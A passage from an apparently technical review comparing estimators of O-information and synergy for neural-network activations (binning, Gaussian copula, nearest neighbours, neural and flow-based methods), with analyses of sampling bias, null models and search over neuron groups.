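Treating the dataset as the whole population of inputs makes the information finite but trivial. Different inputs almost always produce different activations, so the layer's activations determine the input exactly. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the information is 12 bits in every such layer and at every stage of training.

Information about a class label is finite because it cannot exceed the label's entropy, and Geiger considers it possible to estimate with suitable settings and enough data. But the result is trivial again if the dataset is treated as the whole population. Even a single tanh neuron gives each input its own value, so an observer with a lookup table could read the class of every input from that neuron alone. With ten equally frequent classes, two such neurons would carry the full 3.3 bits both individually and as a pair. The whole-minus-sum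 score would be 3.3 − 3.3 − 3.3 = −3.3 bits, and every pair would look purely redundant, whatever the neurons encode. An estimator therefore has to ignore fine differences between activations, and the result depends on how much it ignores.

The problem is worse when the target is a continuous function of the neurons. In the additive readout from the previous section, O-information falls as the noise shrinks. Once the noise is small, each hundredfold reduction in its variance lowers O-information by another 3.3 bits, without limit. In a network with no noise, only numerical rounding would keep O-information finite.

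### Adding noise or quantising the activations

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) made the information finite by adding independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. The layer's information about the input then depends on how many inputs an observer can still tell apart through the noise. On handwritten digits, the network averaged 50 errors both without noise and with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. The internal representations also stayed similar when the noise was small, which supports applying the results to ordinary networks.

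However, the measured information now depends partly on the noise level. If training pulls activations closer together, the measured information falls, even though the noiseless values could still be told apart. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In one example, the worst-case bound of Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 billion samples to keep the error near 0.8 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), but they found that the estimate stopped changing at 4 million.

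A researcher can also add noise to the recordings afterwards, without changing the network. This models an observer who reads each activation imprecisely, and the quantity being measured depends on the noise level chosen. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses the randomness from dropout, a training technique that randomly disturbs neurons.

Quantisation limits each activation to a few possible values. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, trained networks with very low-precision activations, so the rounding is part of the network's own computation. Sorting ordinary activations into bins afterwards can discard differences that the network uses. If the bins are 0.1 wide, activations of 0.51 and 0.59 land in the same one, but the next layer can multiply the gap between them by a large weight.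 In a quantised network, the next layer receives only the rounded values, so measuring those values discards nothing that the network uses. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes such networks as the ideal setting for this kind of study because the information can be computed exactly.

Quantising a network's activations means that the researcher studies a different network. There may also still be too little data, since d neurons with m levels each have mᵈ possible patterns. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) reduced each hidden neuron to one bit. They judge entropy estimates reliable for layers of up to seven neurons with 800 samples, and up to ten neurons with 10,000. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, their estimates fell below the true entropy from about seven or eight neurons on. The estimates then levelled off near 10 bits (log₂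 1,000) because almost every sample had a unique pattern.

### A test case in which every correlation is zero

A continuous version of parity is a hard test for the estimators. Let X₁, X₂ and Z be independent standard normal variables, and let Y = sign(X₁X₂)|Z|. Y is then also standard normal. Given only X₁ or only X₂, Y is equally likely to be positive or negative, so any two of X₁, X₂ and Y are independent and have zero correlation.

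The three together are far from independent. The product of their signs is always positive, so four of the eight octants of the three-dimensional space are empty, and the density in the other four is twice what independence would give. If h is the entropy of one standard normal variable, the joint entropy is 3h − 1 bits, and the total correlation (TC) is 1 bit. Knowing two of the variables reveals the sign of the third, which leaves it with an entropy of h − 1. The dual total correlation (DTC) is therefore (3h − 1) − 3(h − 1) = 2 bits, and

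Ω = 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

This is the same score as for two parity neurons and their target.

### Binning

Binning is the simplest estimator. The researcher divides each neuron's range into intervals, replaces each activation with its interval's number, counts how often each combination of numbers occurs, and puts the observed frequencies into the entropy formulas. This requires no assumption about the shape of the dependence among neurons and little computation for a small group, but it does assume that differences within a bin do not matter.

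The estimate can depend heavily on bin width. Geiger gives an example in which a layer arranges 512 inputs from four equally frequent classes in four clusters. If each cluster has its own bin, the estimated information about the class is the correct 2 bits. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most points share one bin and the estimate is close to zero. If the bins are very narrow, nearly every point has its own bin, and the estimated information about the input approaches its maximum of 9 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that earlier studies with binned activations measured how tightly the activations cluster.

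Tanh has a fixed range, so choosing bins is straightforward, and early information-plane work used 30 bins of equal width. ReLU has no upper limit, and *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) warns that the choice of bins can change the estimate significantly. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a study that used one range for all its ReLU neurons, from zero to the largest activation seen at any point in training. If a few activations are very large, most of the others fall into the first bin. The paper instead places the bin edges according to the distribution of the activations, so that the bins fill more evenly.

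Binning can give very misleading estimates of information even for a single neuron. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) recounts an experiment that multiplied a normally distributed input by a weight, applied an activation function, and binned the result. The true information about the input was infinite for every weight. As the weight grew, the estimate kept rising with ReLU, but with tanh it rose and then fell, because large weights push most activations to the ends of the range, where they share a few bins.

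In the sign-product case, binning works perfectly if each variable is split into two bins at zero. The three variables then become a parity trio again, and the score is −1 bit. With a hundred samples, the estimate averages about −0.98 bits. With three equally filled bins, the middle bin mixes positive and negative values, and the score shrinks to −0.30 bits even with unlimited data. Four equally filled bins restore the full −1 bit because they again have an edge at zero. Someone who did not already know where the signs change would have no reason to prefer four bins to three.

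Using many narrow bins can also give misleading estimates. With 30 bins per variable, three variables have 27,000 possible bin combinations, so 1,000 samples leave most of them empty. Three independent variables would then score about −2.5 bits, which looks like strong synergy. Corrections for this sampling bias are a separate topic.

### The Gaussian copula method

The Gaussian copula method replaces counting with correlations. For each neuron separately, the researcher ranks the activations and replaces each one with the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix of the transformed neurons and treat them as jointly Gaussian. O-information then follows from a formula that Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025), in *FMMI*, derive:

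Ω = ½ [Σ log₂ σᵢ² + (n − 2) log₂ det C − Σ log₂ det C₋ᵢ].

Here n is the number of variables, σᵢ² is the variance of variable i, C is the covariance matrix, and C₋ᵢ is C without variable i. The determinant, det, shrinks towards zero as the variables become easier to predict from one another.

The additive readout provides a check. The two neurons and the readout have variances 1, 1 and 3, and det C is 1. Removing the readout leaves a covariance matrix with determinant 1, and removing either neuron leaves one with determinant 2. Ω is therefore ½ [log₂ 3 + 0 − (0 + 1 + 1)] = −0.21 bits, as in the previous section.

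Ranking continuous activations doesn't change their O-information, which stays the same when a variable is stretched or squeezed without changing its order. The method also takes very little computation, because one covariance matrix covers every group in a layer and scoring a new group takes only a few determinants. This is why the THOI library mentioned in the previous section can work through so many groups. The samples must outnumber the neurons in the group, or the determinant is zero.

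The method assumes that the transformed neurons depend on one another only through their pairwise correlations, as Gaussian variables do. In the sign-product case, these correlations are zero. With 1,000 samples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03, and the estimated O-information is typically well below a thousandth of a bit. More data brings the estimate closer to zero. The failure is hard to notice because the estimate is stable and precise even though it misses the entire interaction.

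Some newer measures share this weakness. In *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025) define M-information as the part of the information between a set of sources and a set of targets that the relations between individual sources and individual targets do not account for. With two sources and one target, it equals the synergy in Bertschinger's definition. Unlike O-information, it is a separate quantity that redundancy cannot cancel. The researchers prove that, for Gaussian variables, computing it is a convex optimisation problem with a single solution, which standard software can find even for large systems. In their tests, they correctly detected higher-order information in a Gaussian imitation of XOR and almost none in a system where each variable copies its own past. But the Gaussian version is calculated from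 a covariance matrix, so it would give zero for the sign-product case, where the true M-information is 1 bit. The researchers also report small false contributions when the covariance matrix was close to singular (having a determinant near zero), which happens easily in noiseless networks.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's method estimates the density around each sample from the distance to its neighbours, so it needs neither bins nor a Gaussian model. To estimate the mutual information between two variables, it finds the distance from each sample to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their differences on the two variables. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance on each variable alone. If the variables are related, samples that are close on one tend to be close on the other, so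 these counts are small for a given k.

Varley (2024), in *I don't fully understand the Kraskov O-information implementation*, asked on a mailing list how the Java Information Dynamics Toolkit (JIDT) extends this to O-information. Joseph Lizier and Pedro Mediano, who work on the toolkit, explained that the distance again comes from the full joint space. For each variable i, the program then makes two counts, one on that variable alone (mᵢ) and one on all the others together (m₋ᵢ). Written out for N samples, with each count including the sample itself, the estimate in nats is

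Ω ≈ (n − 2)[ψ(N) − ψ(k)] + average of Σ [ψ(m₋ᵢ) − ψ(mᵢ)].

The sum runs over the variables and the average over the samples. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large counts. All terms that depend on the distance itself cancel.

The method assumes that the density hardly changes between a sample and its k-th neighbour. It also assumes that k is much smaller than the number of samples, as *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) notes. Both assumptions become harder to satisfy as the group grows, because samples in a high-dimensional space are far apart. Each new group also needs a new neighbour search.

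Estimators have a good record in low dimensions. *On the accurate estimation of information-theoretic quantities from multi-dimensional sample data* (Álvarez Chaves, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared binning, nearest neighbours and kernel density estimation (which places a small bump of probability on each sample) in one to ten dimensions. Nearest neighbours tended to do best, especially with plenty of data. Butakov and colleagues cite other studies in which all three methods fail badly when there are many dimensions or the mutual information is high. Neither comparison covers O-information, however. Mediano says little about the accuracy of his version beyond "it seemed to work".

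The formula suggests how the method would handle the sign-product case. Around a sample well inside an occupied octant, the neighbourhood holds twice as many samples as independence would predict, which contributes −1 bit. Near a change of sign, part of the neighbourhood lies in an empty octant, so the contribution is closer to zero. With k = 4, a rough calculation gives an overall estimate of about −0.75 bits for 1,000 samples and −0.9 bits for 10,000. These figures are predicted, not measured, but they indicate that the method should detect the interaction with a realistic amount of data and underestimate its strength.

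### Training a network to tell real groups from shuffled ones

Neural estimators train a second network to make the measurement. Many of them, including the well-known MINE, train a critic, a network T that assigns a number to each sample. The training raises T on real samples and lowers it on samples in which shuffling has broken the links between the variables. It maximizes

(average of T on real samples) − log(average of eᵀ on shuffled samples).

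This quantity is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and equals it when the critic is optimal. If the shuffling makes all the variables independent, that divergence is the total correlation.

Suppose a critic for the sign-product case outputs +c when the product of the three signs is positive and −c otherwise. All real samples get +c, and so do half of the shuffled ones. With c = 1 the expression gives 0.82 bits, and with c = 3 it gives 0.996 bits, close to the true total correlation of 1 bit. A critic can therefore, in principle, capture an interaction that leaves no correlations, if it learns the right rule. If it doesn't, the estimate is too low, and the output doesn't show by how much.

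One standard way of estimating O-information for n variables splits it into 2(n − 1) mutual informations, each with its own critic, and the errors accumulate. Recent critics do not remove this difficulty. For example, *NMINE* (2026) estimates a normalized version of mutual information using three critics, which compare the joint distribution and the two marginal distributions with uniform distributions. It still handles only two variables at a time, although each may have many dimensions.

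### SΩI

*SΩI* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2024) avoids the separate critics. Its method, score-based O-information estimation, uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density and points towards more probable values. A network can learn the score by learning to remove noise, as many image generators do. The method turns differences between denoisers into estimates of information.

The procedure adds Gaussian noise of strength t to the variables and trains a network to recover the originals under three conditions:

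- in the joint task, every variable is noisy and the network recovers all of them together;
- in the marginal task, the network recovers one noisy variable with no information about the others;
- in the conditional task, the network recovers one noisy variable from its noisy value and the clean values of the others.

If the variables are independent, the others are of no help, and all three tasks have the same best answer. Otherwise the answers differ. Bounoua and colleagues prove that

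TC = ∫ (1/4t²) E‖joint − marginal‖² dt

DTC = ∫ (1/4t²) E‖joint − conditional‖² dt,

where "joint", "marginal" and "conditional" stand for the best reconstructions in the three tasks, E is the average over samples, and the integral runs over all noise strengths. O-information is the first quantity minus the second. In the sign-product case, the clean values of two variables reveal the sign of the third, while heavily blurred values reveal very little. At high noise, the joint reconstruction therefore stays close to the marginal one and far from the conditional one, which makes DTC the larger quantity.

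A group of n variables requires 2n + 1 reconstructions, or 21 for a group of ten, and a single network learns them all. Its input includes the noise level on each variable, and each training step picks one of the reconstructions at random. For a marginal reconstruction, pure noise replaces the other variables. The estimate is the average of the differences between the reconstructions at randomly drawn noise levels.

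They tested the method on artificial systems of six and ten variables whose O-information they could calculate exactly. Each variable was a vector with 5 to 20 entries. In the redundant systems, the variables in a group shared a signal, and each had its own added noise. In the synergistic systems, one variable in a group was the sum of several independent signals, and each of the other variables held one of those signals. The mixed systems contained groups of both kinds. They trained the networks on 100,000 samples and used 10,000 for the estimate.

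SΩI stayed close to the true values in all three settings. Versions built from separate critics did fairly well on redundant systems with short vectors, but got worse as the vectors got longer and did poorly on synergistic systems. When the variables were stretched to have long tails, SΩI was biased for strong synergy. In the mixed systems, it gave very good estimates with more than 10,000 training samples. At 10,000 the estimates varied more from run to run, and at 5,000 they were biased. The estimated gradients of O-information, which show each variable's contribution, had the right sign but some bias until the researchers switched to a larger transformer.

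These tests provide limited evidence about nonlinear interactions, because every artificial system was either Gaussian or a Gaussian system with each coordinate stretched or squeezed separately. Ranking the coordinates undoes this, so the Gaussian copula method would also converge to the right answer on every system, with far less computation, but it was not included in the comparison. Bounoua and colleagues showed that their network can match a known answer that can be computed from a covariance matrix. They did not test whether it would find an interaction that leaves no correlations, such as the sign-product case, or how many samples that would take. The sharp boundaries between occupied and empty octants could be hard to learn at low noise.

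The other obstacle is the amount of training required. Bounoua and colleagues trained their networks for 195,000 steps per system. Repeating this for each of the 161,700 triples in a layer of 100 neurons would take more than 31 billion steps, so SΩI is better suited to checking a few groups that a faster method has picked out.

### Flow matching

Butakov and colleagues proposed a successor with the same aim, an O-information estimator called FMOI. It learns a flow, a rule that gradually moves samples from one distribution to another. Entropy rises as the flow spreads samples out and falls as it packs them together, so the average rate of expansion along the way gives the difference in entropy between start and end. Moving the samples from their joint distribution to one in which all variables are independent raises the entropy by exactly TC. The same network learns a second flow to estimate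 DTC, which ends at a distribution where each variable depends on its own separate copy of the others.

The researchers tested groups of three, four, five, six and eight variables. For each size, they drew 20 random Gaussian systems and gave the network 1,000 samples for training and 1,000 for the estimate. With three variables, the true O-information had an average magnitude of 0.34 nats and the average error was 0.05 nats, or 15%. With eight, the average magnitude was 2.47 nats and the average error was 0.45 nats, or 18%. They describe the estimates as accurate to within 10–15%, which is slightly generous. Averaging the percentage errors of the individual systems instead gives 29% for three variables, so scores near zero are less trustworthy than the 10–15% range implies.

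This is a much smaller sample than SΩI's, though the two sets of tests differ too much to compare directly. These systems were also Gaussian. Butakov and colleagues did test non-Gaussian dependences for mutual information between two variables, using 100,000 training samples, and their estimator outperformed two leading neural estimators. This is indirect evidence that the approach can handle non-Gaussian groups. However, their guarantee of accuracy assumes smooth densities, and the density in the sign-product case drops abruptly to zero wherever a sign changes.

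### Exact zeros from ReLU neurons

Most of these methods assume that the activations have a density, which means that no single value occurs with positive probability. A ReLU neuron that outputs exactly zero for many inputs breaks this assumption. For such a neuron, the entropy formula for continuous variables gives minus infinity. Methods that add and subtract separate entropies may then subtract infinities, even when the O-information is finite.

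If three ReLU neurons are independent and each is off for half of the inputs, all three are off for one input in eight, so 1,000 samples contain about 125 identical rows. Each of these rows is at distance zero from its fourth nearest neighbour, which makes the Kraskov method's neighbour counts meaningless. People often add a tiny amount of random noise to fix this, but the noise then determines which of the 125 rows count as neighbours.

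The Gaussian copula method has to rank activations even when many of them are tied at zero. Breaking the ties at random imposes an arbitrary order on the zeros and lowers the estimates of real correlations. Two identical neurons that are off for half of the inputs would have an estimated correlation of 0.82 instead of 1. Giving every zero the same average rank avoids the arbitrary order but leaves a spike that no Gaussian distribution has.

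Among the neural methods, critics trained on shuffled samples handle exact zeros best, because the zeros are equally common in the real and the shuffled data. *NMINE* compares the data with a uniform distribution, so a spike at zero makes the true divergence infinite. SΩI adds noise that smooths the spikes, but its derivation, like that of the flow method, assumes that the original variables have a density. Neither paper's artificial tests include variables with exact zeros.

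Binning works for ReLU neurons that are often off, because "off" can have its own bin. Splitting their activations into on and off is a natural first choice, though it loses any information they encode in how strongly they fire.

### Matching the estimator to the data

The sample sizes below come from tests on different systems, so they are rough guides. The values for the sign-product case are those calculated above.

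| Estimator | Group size | Samples | Dependence it can find | Sign-product case (true value −1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, two bins per neuron | Up to 7 neurons; up to 10 with more data | 800 for 7 neurons, 10,000 for 10 (Nothnagel and Geiger) | Any that survives the division into bins | −0.98 bits from 100 samples if the division is at zero |
| Gaussian copula | Large groups, if there are enough samples | More than the number of neurons, preferably many times more | Only what pairwise correlations capture after ranking | 0 bits, however many samples |
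| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov) | Small; Álvarez Chaves and colleagues tested related measures in 1 to 10 dimensions | Thousands for a group of three | Any shape, if the density changes slowly between neighbours | About −0.75 bits from 1,000 samples and −0.9 from 10,000 |
| SΩI | 6 and 10 variables in tests | More than 10,000 | Any in principle; only Gaussian dependence in tests | Untested |
| Flow matching (FMOI) | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 variables in tests | 1,000 for training and 1,000 for the estimate | Any smooth dependence in principle; only Gaussian in tests | Untested |

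## Sampling bias, chance levels and the search over groups

Some of the estimators above would give the right answer with unlimited data, but real recordings are limited, and with binned activations the resulting errors tend to go in one direction. For example, three independent neurons have an O-information of zero, but the estimate from a few thousand inputs is usually negative, which looks like synergy.

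### How small samples create synergy

The error starts with the entropy estimate, which is too low on average. In twelve rolls of a fair die, some faces will come up more often than others, so the observed frequencies will be less even than the true probabilities, and less even frequencies have lower entropy. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give the leading term of this bias, which they credit to Miller (1955). For a variable with K possible values and N samples, the estimated entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats.

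For three variables, O-information is

Ω = H(X₁,X₂,X₃) + Σ H(Xᵢ) − Σ H(Xᵢ,Xⱼ),

where the last sum runs over the three pairs. If each variable has m bins, there are m³ possible combinations for the triple, m² for each pair and m for each single variable. When the variables are independent, all of these combinations can occur, and the bias of Ω is

−[(m³ − 1) + 3(m − 1) − 3(m² − 1)]/2N = −(m − 1)³/2N nats.

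With 10 bins and 10,000 samples, this bias is −729/20,000 = −0.036 nats, or −0.053 bits. Most of it comes from the joint entropy of all three variables, which is estimated 0.072 bits too low because the samples are spread over 1,000 combinations of bins. The errors in the three pairwise entropies offset only 0.021 bits.

The number of bins affects the bias far more than the number of samples does. If each neuron is either on or off, (m − 1)³ is 1, and the bias with 10,000 samples is less than 0.0001 bits. But the bias grows with the size of the group, and for ten independent on/off neurons with 10,000 samples, the same reasoning gives −0.22 bits.

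The approximation assumes that every possible combination occurs many times, so N must be much larger than m³. It fails badly for the previous section's example with 30 bins and 1,000 samples, where it gives −17.6 bits but the estimate was about −2.5 bits. The O-information of three variables with 30 bins can't fall below −log₂ 30 = −4.9 bits.

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, measured the bias in simulations with 2 to 50 bins and 500 to 20,000 samples. With 50 bins and 10,000 samples, three independent variables scored −3.11 bits on average, which is closer to the lowest possible score of −5.64 bits than to the true value of zero. The bias was worst when the number of samples lay between m² and m³, where m is the number of bins. With fewer than m² samples, the score is closer to zero only because the pair entropies are also far too low, which cancels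 part of the error.

Three copies of one variable had almost no bias once there were more samples than bins. A fully synergistic triple, in which the third variable was the sum of the other two modulo the number of bins, was biased toward less synergy. Small samples therefore make unrelated variables look synergistic and understate strong synergy, so the two cases are harder to tell apart.

Gehlen and colleagues also tried subtracting the leading term of the bias. With 10 bins and 1,684 samples, this moved the average score of independent triples from −0.377 to −0.142 bits. The correction was only partial, mainly because it requires the number of possible combinations, but they used the number that occurred in the data. With so few samples, about 190 of the 1,000 possible combinations would never appear. They recommend the correction only when N is much larger than m², because at smaller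 N it can worsen the estimate for independent variables.

Gehlen and colleagues chose 1,684 samples to match the number of participants in a Finnish health study. In the real data, they scored all 8.6 million triples of 374 measurements, and the scores peaked almost exactly where those of simulated independent triples did. Most triples that looked synergistic therefore probably consisted of unrelated measurements. Of the 20 most synergistic triples, 18 included a ratio calculated from other measurements, and the researchers excluded such triples as medically irrelevant. Groups of neurons that span several layers raise a similar concern, because the network computes later neurons from earlier ones.

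The Gaussian copula method largely avoids this bias for small groups. Chance correlations between pairs of neurons cancel out of O-information to leading order, because O-information is zero for any two variables. For three Gaussian variables and N samples, the remaining bias is about −1/(2N²) nats, which is less than a millionth of a bit in size when N is 1,000. However, the method cannot detect interactions without correlations, as described in the previous section.

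### Synergy is the most biased part of PID

Sampling bias affects the parts of a partial information decomposition unevenly. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied pairs of neurons with R bins each and a target with S values. Estimating the information that both neurons together carry about the target requires a table with S × R² cells, and the bias grows in proportion to S × R²/N. The table for a single neuron has only S × R cells. Synergy depends on the large table and redundancy on the small ones, so synergy has a much larger bias. This pattern held for Bertschinger's definition, I_min and minimum mutual information.

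They then examined three sets of recordings from the brains of mice and a monkey. Without a correction, the synergy estimates were too high by about 60%, 200% and 800%, while the redundancy estimates hardly changed. One set contained 6,209 pairs of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice, with about 140 trials per session. In that set, estimated synergy was higher than redundancy before the correction and lower after it.

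Lorenz and colleagues corrected the bias in two ways. The first method repeats the calculation on half and a quarter of the data, fits a curve to the results, and extrapolates to an unlimited number of samples. The second shuffles the target values, so that the neurons carry no information about them, and subtracts any synergy that remains in the estimate. In simulations, extrapolation tended to leave synergy slightly too high and shuffling slightly too low, so they recommend a weighted combination of the two. Both corrections worked well if N was larger than 4 × S × R².

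For a pair of neurons with ten bins each and ten image classes, this rule requires 4,000 samples. If the neurons are on/off, it requires only 160. If the target is the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it requires 800,000 samples even for a pair of on/off neurons.

The bias is worse for three sources, where it grows as S × R³/N. Lorenz and colleagues tested this case on magnetic brain recordings from 30 people who were shown an image. Brain activity from before the image appeared cannot carry information about it, yet the uncorrected method detected both information and synergy in that activity. In recordings from after the image appeared, the bias they removed was almost 17 times the remaining synergy, which was not statistically significant.

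Gaussian estimates have the same problem when each source contains many variables. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) gives a direct formula for Bertschinger's definition in Gaussian systems and applies it to brain scans of eight people. Each source was a visual area with more than 1,000 measurement points, and each person saw 8,779 to 9,841 images. Correcting for bias reduced the average synergy from 73 to 24 bits. When Sheelo and colleagues shuffled the target, so that the true information was zero, the uncorrected estimate was still about 127 bits, and synergy was the largest part.

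A correction's accuracy also depends on how it divides the bias among the parts. An earlier method, from *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023), assumes that the non-synergistic information has the same proportional bias as the total. Lorenz and colleagues found that it has much less. In their simulations, the earlier method left errors as large as 30–40% of the true total.

A researcher who only wants to know whether neurons are related may be better off not correcting for sampling bias. Ince and colleagues point out that corrections add random variation, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Running shuffled data through the same uncorrected estimator shows how large a score chance alone would produce.

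### What each shuffle preserves

A shuffled dataset is a null model, an artificial version of the data without the relation being tested. Its usefulness depends on what else the shuffle removes.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every neuron separately | Each neuron's own distribution | All relations among the neurons and the target |
| Shuffle only the target | Relations among the neurons | All information about the target |
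| Shuffle each neuron separately within each target value | What each neuron alone tells about the target | Relations among neurons that remain once the target is known |
| Fit a pairwise model and sample from it | Relations within every pair of variables | Anything that requires three or more variables |
| Shift the target along the text | The order of values within each sequence | The alignment between neurons and target |

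If two neurons are copies of each other and carry no information about the class of an image, the true O-information of the two neurons and the class is zero. With ten bins, ten classes and 10,000 samples, the leading term of the estimation bias is +0.006 bits, because copies can produce only a few of the possible combinations. Shuffling the class preserves the copying and gives the right chance level. Shuffling each neuron separately destroys the copying and gives a chance level of −0.053 bits.

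Even a well-chosen shuffle may not isolate an unusual interaction. Shuffling the neurons within each target value removes the synergy from both XOR and the additive readout from the earlier sections, so both would pass a synergy test based on this shuffle. A pairwise model separates them. The additive circuit is Gaussian, so a Gaussian model with the same correlations reproduces its score exactly. In a pairwise model of XOR, the three variables are independent and the score is zero. A pairwise model also reproduces the scores of AND and OR, since their pairwise relations determine the whole distribution.

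*A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) used a null of this kind in simulations, comparing networks that contained a planted three-way interaction with networks that had only pairwise ones. As the planted interaction was strengthened in steps, nearest-neighbour estimates detected it more often, while Gaussian estimates stayed low. But ordinary mutual information between a single source and the target responded most strongly. The planted interaction had also changed the pairwise relations, so it could be detected without a higher-order measure.

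Tests against shuffled data also need many shuffled versions. *A Generalized Framework of Antisymmetric Polyspectral Indices for Identifying High-Order Neural Interactions* (2026) tested random noise containing no interactions against 1, 5, 25 or 100 shuffled versions. With only a few versions, small p-values came up more often than they should when there is no effect. Using more versions reduced the problem, but it did not quite disappear even with 100.

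### Successive tokens are not independent samples

All the sample sizes above assume independent samples. A language model produces activations for every token, so a few long documents yield a million rows. But neighbouring tokens share a topic, a sentence and most of their context, and a neuron that responds to legal language may stay active for a whole page. Two unrelated neurons can then appear related because both happened to be active in the same few documents.

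Persistence in activations from token to token can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose each neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one token earlier, and this correlation decays geometrically with distance. Chance correlations between two such neurons are then about as large with 10,000 successive tokens as with 1,050 independent ones. Shuffling the tokens destroys this persistence along with the relation under test, so the estimated chance level will be too low and unrelated neurons will pass the test.

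Brain researchers have the same difficulty with signals that change slowly. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) compares real signals with copies whose phases have been randomized. Randomizing the phases preserves each signal's correlation with its own past but removes directed dependence between signals. The choice of comparison signals affects the chance level. In *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025), artificial signals with the frequency content of real scalp recordings gave higher information values than white noise.

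Randomizing phases is less suitable for ReLU neurons because it does not preserve their exact zeros. Two simpler methods for text are shifting the target along each document by a random distance and swapping whole sequences of target values between documents of equal length. A researcher with enough text can also take one token from each document, which removes most of the dependence between samples but requires running the model on far more text.

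### How much synergy is unusual

If a group scores well beyond the chance level, its neurons are probably related, but their synergy may still be ordinary. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi and colleagues asked how common synergy is among all possible systems. For three Gaussian variables, the three correlations determine the O-information, so each system is a point in a three-dimensional space. Synergy dominates in about 63% of that space. For eight Gaussian variables, they needed more than 1,000 random draws to find one system with positive O-information.

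On/off variables show the same trend. If all probability distributions are equally likely, the formula gives an average O-information of about −0.05 bits for three variables. In large systems, each additional variable lowers the average by 0.28 bits.

These are random systems, not trained networks. Liardi and colleagues say that nobody knows whether large real systems tend as strongly towards synergy, and that evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors. Training might also increase redundancy among neurons, or it might reduce it.

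They drew the Gaussian systems' covariance matrices from a Wishart distribution, which describes covariance matrices calculated from a limited number of samples of independent variables. In the formula they report, the number of samples equals the number of variables. The covariance matrix of eight independent Gaussian neurons recorded on eight inputs would follow the same distribution, and the average score would be −6.8 bits. With 1,000 inputs, the average would be within 0.0001 bits of zero. The result for eight variables is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from a well-sampled layer.

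It is still a good reason not to treat a negative score as a discovery. It is better to compare the score with those of random groups of the same size from the same layer, or with that of the same neurons before training. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more formal version of this comparison for PID. It normalizes each value against null models instead of dividing it by an entropy, which makes different systems easier to compare and provides a significance test.

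*Statistical Dark Matter* also describes the opposite error, in which fitted pairwise models lose synergy, as mentioned earlier. The loss grew with the number of variables, even though the models matched the original averages and covariances to within about 1%. Factor analysis, which explains many variables by a few hidden ones, lost more synergy when it used fewer hidden variables. So when a Gaussian method finds little synergy in a layer and a binned method finds a lot, either could be wrong. Running the binned method on shuffled data can show how much of its score is due to chance.

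### Searching 11 billion triples

A layer of 4,096 neurons has 11.4 billion triples, more than 1,300 times as many as Gehlen and colleagues scored. At a million scores per second, scoring them all would take a little over three hours. There are 11.7 trillion groups of four, which would take about four and a half months at the same rate.

Batched search is faster because it scores many groups at once. With the Gaussian copula method, for example, a graphics processor can compute the determinants for thousands of groups together. Every group still gets a score, so the search misses no interaction that the estimator can detect, but the number of groups still limits whether the search is feasible.

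Sampled search scores random groups, which is a good way to learn what a typical group looks like. It can also find rare kinds of group, since a million random triples would include about 100 of a kind that makes up one triple in 10,000. However, a million draws would have only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of including one particular triple.

Greedy search starts with the best-scoring small group, tries adding each remaining neuron, keeps the one that improves the score most, and repeats. With 4,096 neurons, extending a pair to a triple requires computing only 4,094 scores. The method works if part of a synergistic group scores better than unrelated neurons.

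No pair within a parity triple shows any dependence, so a greedy search will start with whichever pair has the largest chance fluctuation. The probability that a random pair belongs to the triple is about 1 in 2.8 million. Methods that swap neurons in and out at random have the same problem, because the score stays flat until all three neurons are present. Starting with a large group and removing neurons would avoid this problem, but binning cannot handle thousands of neurons, and the Gaussian copula method cannot detect parity.

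This failure depends on each neuron taking the value +1 on exactly half of the inputs. If the three neurons are still independent but take the value +1 on 60% of inputs, each pair carries 0.029 bits about the target, which is more than 100 times the sampling bias of a pair with 10,000 samples. A search that begins with all 8.4 million pairs would find the right ones and then add the third neuron. Many ReLU neurons are off for most inputs, so pairs from real parity-like groups may often carry detectable information about the target.

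A complete search for parity can also be fast. If the neurons and a yes/no target take the values +1 and −1, the product of three neurons' values and the target averages +1 or −1 for a parity triple. For balanced, unrelated neurons and 10,000 samples, the average is typically within 0.01 of zero. Computing it for every triple in a layer by matrix multiplication takes about 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern graphics processor can finish in under a minute. Greedy search is therefore a poor choice for triples when the researcher knows what kind of interaction to look for. The search remains difficult for larger groups or unknown kinds of interaction. Liardi and colleagues note more generally that finding the best statistical model is fast when each variable depends on at most one other, but NP-hard when a variable can depend jointly on several, which means that no known method solves every case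 efficiently.

Giving the whole layer a single score also avoids the search over groups. M-information, from the previous section, does this, but one score for 4,096 neurons does not identify the ones that interact.

### The best group needs new data

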